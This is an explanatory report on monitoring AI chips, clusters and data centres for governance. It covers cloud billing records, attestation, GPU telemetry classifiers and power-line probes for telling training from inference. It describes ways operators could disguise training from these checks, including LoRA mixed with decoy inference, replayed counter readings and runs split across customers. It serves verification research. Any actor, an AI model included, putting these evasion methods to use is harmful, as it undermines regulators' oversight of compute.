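# Monitoring AI compute at the level of the chip and the cluster, and hardware mechanisms for verifying how accelerators are used

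## What is being monitored, by whom and for what purpose?

AI compute monitoring means finding out where the specialised processors used for artificial intelligence are, what they are running, and how much of their work goes into any one job. Cloud providers already do some of this when they meter customers' usage for billing. Governments want more monitoring because the most capable models take enormous numbers of these processors to build, and processors can't be copied the way datasets and algorithms can. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites figures that put high-end data-centre AI chips at less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them could leave nearly all other computing unaffected. Researchers are also studying whether the chips could supply the evidence themselves, in a form that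 convinces someone who does not trust their owner.

### From the chip to the data centre

The basic unit is the accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as NVIDIA's H200 graphics processor (GPU) or Google's TPU. Large jobs need many of them. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes the GB200 system, in which each server is a flat tray with four GPUs and two general-purpose processors (CPUs). Eighteen trays fill a rack, and very fast links called NVLink connect all 72 GPUs. Traffic to other racks leaves each tray through four network cards, over a slower network called InfiniBand at 400 gigabits per second. NVIDIA kept this layout for its newer Vera Rubin rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and uses NVLink inside the rack and InfiniBand or Ethernet outside it.

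Such a rack stands a little over two metres tall on about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in a data centre that does no AI work commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI. Air cannot remove enough heat from an AI rack, so operators pump liquid past the chips and release the heat through large cooling units outside the building. Satellites can photograph those units, which is one reason a big AI site is hard to hide.

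A cluster is a set of accelerators joined by fast network links so that they can work on one job. A data centre is the building or campus that houses them. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle as the largest site as of November 2026. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of San Diego. By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt site holds about 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that, at peak, a whole facility draws about 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs alone, because of CPUs, networking, cooling and losses. Inferring the number of chips from a facility's electricity use therefore requires an accurate value for that ratio.

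The difference between a cluster and a data centre matters for monitoring because one campus can run many jobs at once for several customers, and its owner may not be its user. In Epoch AI's data on individual sites, Oracle owns Stargate Abilene and OpenAI uses it, SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 and Anthropic uses it, and Fluidstack's Lake Mariner site has two listed users, Anthropic and G42. A satellite image gives a fair idea of how much computing a site could do but almost no idea of who is doing it.

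### Training, inference and FLOP

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same accelerators can do both.

Chip speed is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A single H100 would need about 16,000 years to do that much computation, and a 2024 iPad Pro about 400,000 years. xAI used the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s, which would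 take about two months at full speed.

Regulators like to use total training compute because they can write a number into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. But the total is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) treats this as the main structural threat to any fixed threshold.

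### Where, what and how much

The operator is whoever controls the chips and makes claims about them, such as a start-up that rents 5,000 accelerators and says it uses them only for inference. The verifier is whoever checks those claims, such as the cloud company that rents out the accelerators. A verifier may want to know where a chip is, what it is computing, or how much computing goes into one job. People often conflate these questions under the word "monitoring", although they require evidence from different sources.

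Location can be monitored at the level of the single chip, since a verifier can in principle check where one chip is without knowing anything about its neighbours. However, a chip's location does not show where its users are. A chip in a permitted building can still serve a customer on another continent, because for most AI work the network delay is trivial compared with the time the model takes to respond.

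Evidence of what a chip is computing comes from both the chip and the cluster. A chip's power draw, memory use and mix of instructions all indicate something about the kind of work it is doing. But accelerators are general-purpose enough to run climate simulations as well as neural networks, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, saw no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it was training a model. Traffic between chips provides some of the missing evidence, because training a large model on many chips requires constant communication between them. The hardware does not reveal intent at either level. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime use the same equipment, and differ at most in code and data.

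Measuring how much computing goes into one job requires monitoring the cluster, because even a perfect count of one chip's operations does not show which other chips worked on the same job. The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is about 116,000 days of work for one H100 at full speed, which an operator could spread over 1,000 chips for four months or 10,000 chips for twelve days. Each of those 10,000 chips would have done only twelve days of work, which might look like a modest experiment. Inspecting a chip's memory does not help much either. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split its parameters into shards across many chips, and a verifier who finds one shard knows neither the contents of the others nor how many there are. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat the wiring of a cluster, meaning which accelerators connect to which, as something worth verifying. If the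 job runs across several sites or cloud providers, the verifier needs information from more than one cluster.

### Four verifiers and their opponents

A cloud provider monitoring a tenant has the best view, because it owns the machines, controls the building and already records chip-hours, network use and power for business reasons. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that these records are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing the run has used, without inspecting the customer's code or data. The records can't show what the training data contained or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. The opponent here is a tenant who can change its software but has no physical access to the hardware. The weak point is the provider, which sees only its own share of a customer's computing. It may also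 have a financial stake in the customer or be the same company, so Heim and colleagues would extend providers' duties to firms that supply their own computing.

When a chip maker or an exporting government monitors a buyer, by contrast, the buyer has the chip after the sale, with unlimited time and privacy. The chief worry is diversion, the movement of exported chips to a country or user not permitted to have them, so the verifier first needs to know where the chip is. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that exporters and US Commerce Department officials had no reliable means of oversight at this stage. Evidence has to come from the chip over a network or from an inspector who visits the site. Chip makers also have a commercial motive for monitoring. O'Gara and colleagues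 mention customers who bought NVIDIA's cheaper gaming GPUs in bulk and wired them together for AI training, against the company's terms.

A domestic regulator watching a developer has legal powers that neither of the others has. It can demand records and punish false ones, and the developer has a good deal to lose because its offices, staff and assets are within reach of a court. The regulator mainly wants to know how much compute went into a given model, and at present it mostly has to take the developer's word for it. Ansari reviewed the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found that all three relied on compute figures reported by the companies themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

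The hardest case is one state checking another. No court can enforce the verifier's demands, and the other side may have government hackers and hardware laboratories. Shavit notes that a government could also order several of its companies to lend chips to a single training run, so that an audit of any one company would find little. The inspected state will not reveal its military or commercial secrets to a rival. But states have accepted intrusive inspections in exchange for the right to conduct their own, as Russia did when it let Americans inspect its missiles under the START treaties.

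These cases differ both in access and in whether the opponent needs to look innocent. Shavit assumes an operator who will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply, and a tamper-evident seal may be enough to deter such an operator. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings along similar lines. A treaty partner would normally be covert. A smuggling ring whose chips have already arrived has little reason to appear compliant, and a seal will not deter it if no inspector will ever see the chips.

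### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Ansari sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by function: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Monitoring detects what is happening on the hardware, verification establishes whether a particular claim is true, and enforcement restricts or penalises an operator who breaks the rules.

Suppose a provider monitors compute use through billing records, which show that a customer held 2,000 H100s for 90 days. Those chips cannot have performed more than about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in that time. The customer declares a training run of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. The declaration may be true, because chips in real use fall well short of their top speed. To verify it, the provider needs further evidence about what the chips did during those 90 days. If the declaration turns out to be false, the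 provider can suspend the account, a form of enforcement that requires no new technology.

Further evidence can come from inside or outside the chip. Telemetry is what a chip reports about itself, such as its power, temperature and memory use. An H100, for instance, already counts its operations, memory accesses and NVLink traffic. A side channel is a physical trace of computation that someone can measure from outside the chip. For example, a sensor on the supply line can detect current that rises and falls with each step of a calculation. Telemetry is detailed and easy to collect, but it passes through software that the operator may control. Side-channel measurement avoids that software but requires an instrument next to the machine.

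Remote attestation is a statement of a chip's identity and the software it is running, signed with a key held inside the chip. It is meant to let people trust this information from a distance. CNAS reports that Google uses on-chip features of this sort to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Hardware-enabled mechanism is the broadest term, covering any feature of a chip or its enclosure that supports a check or a limit on how the chip is used. One example is a security module that stops the chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews its licence.

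That licence is a means of enforcement, whereas attestation only provides information, and a chip could have either without the other. CNAS therefore distinguishes between them. It uses "verification" to mean that the chip's user cooperates by making a claim that another party can check, and it treats an operating licence as something a government might fall back on if the user refuses. The functions also differ in maturity. Ansari rates several kinds of monitoring as deployable today, including cloud billing records and power metering, but only one of the six verification mechanisms, physical inspection.

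### Where the idea came from

Shavit set out the first full technical plan in March 2023, after other researchers had written about computing power as a lever for AI policy and about the lessons of nuclear arms control for it. Under the plan, chips would occasionally log traces of the models they were training for inspectors to examine later. American export controls had cut China off from the fastest chips in October 2022, and Shavit hoped that such blanket bans might become unnecessary if the two governments could agree on acceptable uses and check them. Two reports in January 2024 brought the subject to Washington and turned it towards the export controls themselves. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, published on 8 January, argued that much of the necessary technology was already in commercial chips but needed hardening against determined owners. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*,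 published on 18 January, introduced the term and examined whether such features could justify exempting some chips from the controls. It also catalogued the ways an owner might attack these features. Hardware-security engineers joined the policy researchers at a workshop that August, and the resulting report, by O'Gara and colleagues, consists largely of open research questions.

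## What does one chip reveal about the job it is running?

Two experiments in 2026 came close to a straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model, which Shavit could not find in 2023. In each, researchers used a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to detect training from a short stretch of GPU readings. The classifier was right 98% of the time in one experiment and 97% in the other. But when the researchers disguised the training in a way that was new to the classifier, it detected as little as 43% of it.

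### Why training leaves a physical mark

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. The backward pass then calculates gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. The optimizer update uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass.

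The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. A typical layer needs one multiplication in the forward pass, to compute its output, and two in the backward pass, one for the gradients of its weights and one for the gradients of its inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own backward pass. If the forward pass takes F operations, a whole training step takes about 3F.

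These phases show in the chip's power draw. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that an H100 drew about 72.5 watts when idle and 696 watts in a stress test, just under the chip's 700-watt limit. Wang and colleagues recorded GPU power ten times a second in 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The forward pass appeared as a short burst of high power, and the backward pass as a longer stretch with more variation. The optimizer update draws less power because it does little arithmetic and mostly moves data to and from memory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this brief dip was the clearest sign of training. Power drops further whenever the job pauses to save a copy of the model.

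Language model inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power. In the second, called decode, it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Decode lasts longer than prefill, and it draws less power because the chip spends much of the time waiting for data from memory. A busy server alternates between the two phases, but its power draw does not show the deep, regular drops that occur when a training job saves its work.

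Training also needs more memory than inference. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) gives the usual requirement for training as 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the weights and the optimizer's records. Inference needs only two bytes per parameter for the weights at 16-bit precision. A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore need 128 gigabytes for training and 16 gigabytes to hold its weights for inference. However, an inference server also stores a record of every conversation in progress, which can fill tens of gigabytes. Training can also keep some of its data off the GPU. Yang and colleagues moved most of the training data for a 14-billion-parameter model into the host computer's memory and needed only 5.4 gigabytes of working space for it on each H100.

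A single reading of power or memory is poor evidence of what job a chip is running. Wang and colleagues found that once a GPU nears its power limit, extra work makes the job longer but hardly raises the power, so heavy inference and training can draw the same amount. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic doesn't reliably distinguish training from other work either. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 (35.3%) fell within the range typical of training. Prefill was among the closest matches. To tell such work from training, a classifier has to use how the readings change over time.

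Some kinds of training also produce a weaker signal than others. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning, freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. The frozen layers need no gradients for their own weights, so the backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass instead of twice as much. The optimizer also updates far fewer parameters, which shortens the dip.

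### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that every recent NVIDIA GPU already provides: how busy the processor is, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the host computer. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the job, and they contain none of the customer's code or data.

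The researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The researchers cut each run into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window, including averages, variability and signs of a repeating cycle. Their classifier was a random forest, which took a vote among 400 decision trees.

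Across the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Five-second windows worked almost as well. The researchers never tested the classifier on a run it had learned from, but it could have seen other runs of the same workload. When they held back an ordinary workload entirely, average accuracy was 97.6%, so the classifier was doing more than recognizing workloads it had already seen.

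The classifier also transferred well to new hardware. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each model. It scored 100% on eight of the nine and at least 99.4% on the B200, although these figures appear to cover only undisguised jobs. Varied training data was essential. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. All nine models were NVIDIA's, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on Google's TPUs or Huawei's accelerators.

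In each of five rounds, the researchers invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. Some changed how hard the chip worked or how much memory it used, some imitated other kinds of work, and some mixed training with inference or spread it over several GPUs. In the last round, the evader knew exactly how the previous classifier worked.

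A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs did badly against many of these disguises. It missed one family completely and caught 6% of another. After training on examples of a family, it caught every case in that family. In the most informative test, the classifier was trained on other disguises and tested on one it had never seen. Detection then averaged 92.2% and was above 90% for 15 of the 20 families. It was lowest, at 42.6%, when an evader who knew the classifier mixed LoRA fine-tuning with inference. Detection was 59.1% for training that kept the chip lightly loaded, and between 80% and 88% for the other three families.

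Disguises that used several GPUs were the easiest to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. Rahman and Tajdari take this as a sign that the defender has the advantage in the cases that matter, since a large model needs many chips. They may well be right, but they tested at most eight GPUs in one machine and used only standard AI software. An evader who wrote custom low-level code for the GPU might do better, and a state or a large AI company would have people who could write it.

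Training takes about three times as much energy per token as inference, and they also argue that this sets a limit no evader can escape. But the nine counters do not include the number of tokens, so an operator can process fewer tokens to bring the energy down to a level that looks innocent. The energy argument therefore shows that an operator may have to process fewer tokens to hide training, but not that training cannot be hidden.

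### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables supplying power to a single H200 and took about 10 million readings a second, in recordings five seconds long. Their main collection had 930 recordings, of which 680 came from 17 open models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each recorded during inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 were of non-AI work and an idle chip.

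The classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and it was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Nearly all the useful information lay below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 as many readings. A slower, much cheaper instrument might therefore be enough.

The researchers then made another 680 recordings using four disguises. The detection rates below are 95% intervals across the 17 models. The loss of speed is relative to ordinary full fine-tuning and is reported for four of the models.

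| Disguise | Detection by a classifier trained only on ordinary jobs | Detection by a classifier also trained on the other three disguises | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer update broken up | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Training slowed down | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training mixed with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

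A loss of 28% to 69% means that a 30-day training run would take between 42 and 98 days, or need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips. Few companies would accept that for long, but a government might. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that capable states could probably fool classifiers of this kind at limited cost, and that even a doubling of training time might not deter them. The measured losses are roughly that large. But for three of the four disguises, the operator would suffer this loss and still be caught almost every time.

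The exception was again LoRA mixed with inference. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that checks for the dip during the optimizer update, which raised detection to at least 98%. But they designed the rule for this disguise, so the result does not show how well they would have detected one they had not anticipated. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings they had not used to set it. More reassuringly, LoRA adapts an existing model, so the disguise that worked best in both experiments would help someone modify a model in secret, but not build a large new one from scratch.

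Accuracy would probably be somewhat lower in a real data centre, for two reasons. First, the inference recordings contained only prefill. Decode, like the optimizer update, is slowed by memory and fairly quiet, so a server that alternates between prefill and decode might look more like training than these recordings did. Second, every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that each training step of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, takes about 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording could miss the update. Longer recordings would solve this second problem, but solving the first requires new data, preferably from more than one chip.

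The two experiments can be compared only loosely, because the teams used different chips, models and versions of each disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe is better than the telemetry classifier at catching disguises, but they give the classifier's average against unseen disguises as 98.2%, when it was 92.2%.

### Who controls the readings?

The more important difference is who controls the counters. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that whoever has full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. An operator could also record the counters during a permitted job and play them back during a forbidden one. Improving the classifier would not help, because the replayed readings would be genuine readings of the permitted job.

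How much this matters depends on the verifier. A cloud provider checking a tenant controls the host, so it can use the counters today. A regulator or foreign government checking the hardware's owner cannot rely on the counters unless something protects them from tampering. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results assume such protection, and existing chips do not provide it well enough to satisfy a hostile verifier.

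The operator can change what the verifier's own probe measures only by changing the current the chip draws, which is why the disguises slow the job so much. However, someone has to install the probe, protect it and probably keep people on site, and a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 probes unless the verifier checked only a sample. Metering the power supply to a rack or a whole building would take far less equipment but would mix the signals of many chips.

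The probe also measures only one thing, while the counters provide nine different measurements at no cost. But the chip's own power reading is fairly coarse. Vercellino and colleagues put its error at about ±5%, and Wang and colleagues note that the sensors on the A100 and H100 sample only part of the time, so they can miss short spikes.

Using both kinds of instrument would make deception harder, because the operator would have to fake counter readings that matched the real current. Rahman and Tajdari found a small example when they compared GPU telemetry with readings from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads. The parts of the computer other than the GPU usually drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts under four families of disguise. The extra draw, which the GPU's counters could not have revealed, arose because the disguise itself kept the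 computer's main processor busy.

Monfared and colleagues explore a method that needs neither trusted counters nor a probe. The verifier sends the GPU a calculation and times the answer. A late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with other work, but does not indicate what that work is.

### False alarms among 10,000 chips

Whether a detection rate of 98.9% is high enough to act on depends on how common training is among the chips under observation.

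Suppose a cloud provider runs the telemetry classifier once on 10,000 chips, of which 100 are training. The classifier catches 98.9% of the 100, or about 99. It also wrongly flags 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303. Only about a quarter of the 402 flagged chips are training. In the experiment, where 62% of the runs were training, more than 97% of flags were correct. If all 100 training chips used the disguise that is hardest to detect, the classifier would catch about 43 of them and still raise about 303 false alarms.

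If errors in separate windows were independent, the provider could reduce false alarms by requiring flags from two windows. The expected number of false alarms would fall to 9,900 × 0.0306², or about 9, and the classifier would still catch about 98 of the 100 training chips. Requiring a third flag would nearly eliminate the false alarms.

Errors are unlikely to be that independent. An inference service that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it at one o'clock, because it is doing the same work. Rahman and Tajdari's data also suggest that errors persist. When they lengthened the window from 15 seconds to two minutes, accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0%. If most errors had been momentary, eight times as much data should have removed far more of them. In the worst case, where the classifier always misjudges the same 3.06% of chips, repeated readings would not remove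 any of the 303 false alarms.

Repeated readings should help with passing events, such as a job starting up or a sudden rush of long prompts, and against an operator who hides training only part of the time. They will not help against a disguise that works in every window. The provider can instead require a higher score before it flags a chip, which reduces false alarms but misses more training.

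Persistent errors should be easier to investigate because they should come in groups. If one customer runs the same unusual inference service on 300 chips, the provider can ask that customer about all 300 flags at once. The classifier is therefore a reasonable way to choose which customers to ask, but a poor basis for cutting anyone off automatically.

### What the signals leave out

Even a correct "training" flag doesn't show how large the model is or whether it is being trained from scratch or fine-tuned. Both experiments treated training as a single category. Rahman and Tajdari's examples ranged from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and an image classifier used as a student exercise to models with 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning repeats the same forward pass, backward pass and update as training from scratch. A chip training a hobby project could therefore receive the same label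 as a chip doing one ten-thousandth of the work of training a frontier model.

The label does not identify the model, data, purpose or customer, or give the size of the whole job. The readings can give a rough idea of how much work that one chip has done. Wang and colleagues found that energy use on an H200 running one type of fine-tuning rose almost in a straight line with the number of operations. However, this relationship depends on the hardware and the software settings, so the verifier would have to know both.

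Some of these omissions are deliberate, because a customer is more likely to accept monitoring that cannot expose its model or data. But that privacy depends on which readings are taken. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which attackers used physical traces to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. A verifier with a sensitive enough probe might learn more than it was supposed to, so an inspected company would want limits on what the probe could record.

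### Does reinforcement learning blur the line?

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, which has so far been fairly clean. Developers use this method to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and an update makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Writing the answers is inference, although its purpose is to train the model.

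It also often takes up most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) puts the share at 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers were limited to about 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share was above 95%. Yang and colleagues measured eight other set-ups and found shares between 32% and 71%, with the lowest for a task whose answers averaged 70 tokens.

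The information a single chip reveals depends on how the operator arranges the work. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes three arrangements. The same chips can alternate between writing answers and updating the model, so each chip shows both patterns. The operator can instead use two separate groups of chips that either wait for each other or work at the same time. With separate groups, a chip that only writes answers never performs a backward pass or an optimizer update, so it shows no training signature.

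*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements from the development of Olmo 3, an open model family. During reinforcement learning, the chips writing answers drew about 600 watts each, while the chips updating the model drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers. Someone who assumed that training draws more power than inference would have mistaken each group for the other. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, writing answers took 87% of the energy used in the final stages of training specific to that model. Morrison and colleagues call this work "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment".

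Yang and colleagues go further and run training and answer-writing on the same GPU at once to save time. On an H100, the units that multiply matrices were active 10% of the time when the chip was only writing answers, 56% when it was only training, and 51% when it did both. By that measure the combined job looks like training, but the separate phases that a classifier might look for now overlap. Sharma and colleagues lowered their GPUs' clock speeds, which saved up to 28% of the energy with very little loss of speed, but also changed the power pattern in every phase. Neither group was trying to hide anything, so a classifier would need regular retraining to keep up with even ordinary engineering changes.

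Neither classification experiment lists reinforcement learning among its training jobs, so we don't know how reliably a classifier would detect it. The closest evidence comes from a disguise that mixed training with inference, which is roughly what happens in reinforcement learning when the same chips alternate between the two. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 52% to 60% of this disguised training when it had learned from ordinary jobs alone, 87% when it had learned from other disguises, and all of it when it had learned from examples of the same disguise. That suggests a classifier could learn to recognise reinforcement learning on chips that do both, if someone collected recordings of it. This would not help with chips used only to generate answers.

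Some inference contributes to a new model even though no weight update directly follows it. Morrison and colleagues' project used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer to generate training data with existing models. The estimated carbon emissions from this work were slightly higher than those from all the final training runs combined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raised the possibility that weight updates would become a small fraction of the computing needed to train a model. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

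For now, monitoring individual chips remains useful for detecting that training is taking place, because most of the computing for Olmo 3's final models still went into conventional training, and even reinforcement learning needs some chips to perform updates. It is less useful for measuring the amount of training. A regulator who counted only the chips that appeared to be training would have missed about 87% of the energy used in the final stages of Olmo 3's largest reasoning model. To count the rest, the regulator would need to know that the chips generating answers and the chips performing updates belonged to the same job.

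## What does the whole cluster reveal that one chip cannot?

A single chip holds very little information about which chips in a cluster are working on the same job, for how long and for whom. An H100 in training does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second, or 40% of its top speed. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would therefore take one H100 about 2.9 million days, and finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 of them. The GPUs alone would draw up to 20 megawatts, and the whole facility between 40 and 50. Each chip would do about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or 1/29,000 of the job.

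If 29 customers each rented 1,000 of those chips and trained their own models for 100 days, each model would take about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. Every chip would run as intensively and for as long as before, and its readings would look much the same. But none of the customers would cross the threshold, which the single developer exceeded tenfold.

Even for a whole cluster, the number of chips gives only a rough idea of the size of a run. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That implies about half as much useful work per chip as in the calculation above, so different reasonable assumptions about efficiency can change the estimate by a factor of two.

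### What cloud providers already record

Most later work on monitoring clusters builds on Heim and colleagues' 2024 paper, which proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. Providers would secure their data centres, keep records, check customers' claims and cut off customers who broke the rules. The paper drew on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with providers, and rated record keeping highly feasible.

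Billing records show what hardware a customer ordered and for how many hours. The provider holds them, and customers would find them hard to falsify. The records set a ceiling on the customer's computing, as in the earlier example of 2,000 rented H100s. At the precision common in training, a customer who has used fewer than 28 million H100-hours cannot have done 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The 29,000-chip run would appear as about 69 million chip-hours, which gives a ceiling of 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

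The ceiling does not show how the customer divided those hours between a large model, failed experiments and inference. Providers can narrow the estimate by measuring operations, memory traffic or power on each machine, but it is still a maximum, because not every operation contributes to the final model. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer who moves from one provider to the next can keep the total at each one low, but the rate will still be high enough to attract attention.

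Network records show which machines could have worked together and which ones did. In data parallelism, a common way to divide up training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the groups combine their gradients, exchanging roughly as much data as the model contains. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of a single layer and must exchange results during each forward and backward pass, so they need even faster links. Training therefore produces heavy, regular traffic inside the cluster and little traffic to the outside.

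Traffic data do not reveal what the model is learning, and a customer can change the traffic pattern if it accepts slower training. A foreign government would have to trust the provider's records or install its own equipment on the network.

US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, put part of this approach into practice. It required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. It also required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models. But 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second is the combined top speed of about 100,000 H100s, so the 29,000-chip cluster would have fallen below the first reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers, but the US government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that the order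 had at least shown that such reporting was workable, although nobody had tested the reports against a company trying to deceive the government.

Developers that own their data centres are harder to monitor because no independent provider sends them a bill. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for these companies, and note that financial regulators face a similar problem when corporations run their own banks.

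### A rhythm in the electricity supply

A verifier can measure a facility's electricity use without relying on the operator's records. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study of how often detecting training from power use would raise false alarms. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since provided estimates, but from simulated power readings rather than a real facility.

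The method detects a rhythm in power use that is much stronger in a cluster than in a single chip. About once a second during a large training run, the chips all pause their calculations together to exchange gradients, and power drops by roughly 30%. A lone chip has no others to exchange gradients with, and on a single A100 the rhythm changed the power by only a few watts out of about 370. In a cluster, the swings add together because they happen at the same time. The combined swing of 10,000 synchronised chips is 10,000 times that of one chip, compared with only about 100 times if the chips fluctuated independently.

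In the simulated facility, one job takes 90% of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is either training or inference. For training, the researchers adapted a published model of how AI data centres disturb the electricity grid. They added a slow drift in the rhythm of the power draw, because one slow chip or a change in temperature can change the length of every step. They wrote the inference model themselves. Its power draw fluctuates a lot but has no steady rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

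The detector is a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for following a faint signal whose frequency drifts. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures the power at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The contrast of a frequency is the natural logarithm of its power divided by the median power across the 23. The tracker then considers every path that takes one frequency from each frame, and finds the one with the highest score:

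score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

A training rhythm scores high because the path can follow a strong signal with little change in frequency. In random noise, the strongest frequency jumps from frame to frame, and the penalty for those jumps cancels much of the contrast. The researchers set the alarm so that simulated inference triggered it in 1% of five-minute windows.

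When the operator did not try to hide the training, the tracker detected it in 96% to 100% of windows, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency detected it in 98% of windows with no drift but only 23% with moderate drift.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that records energy only every few minutes would therefore be useless, but the meter required is far slower and simpler than the probe that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped to a single GPU. One such meter could also cover a whole facility.

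### What hiding the rhythm costs

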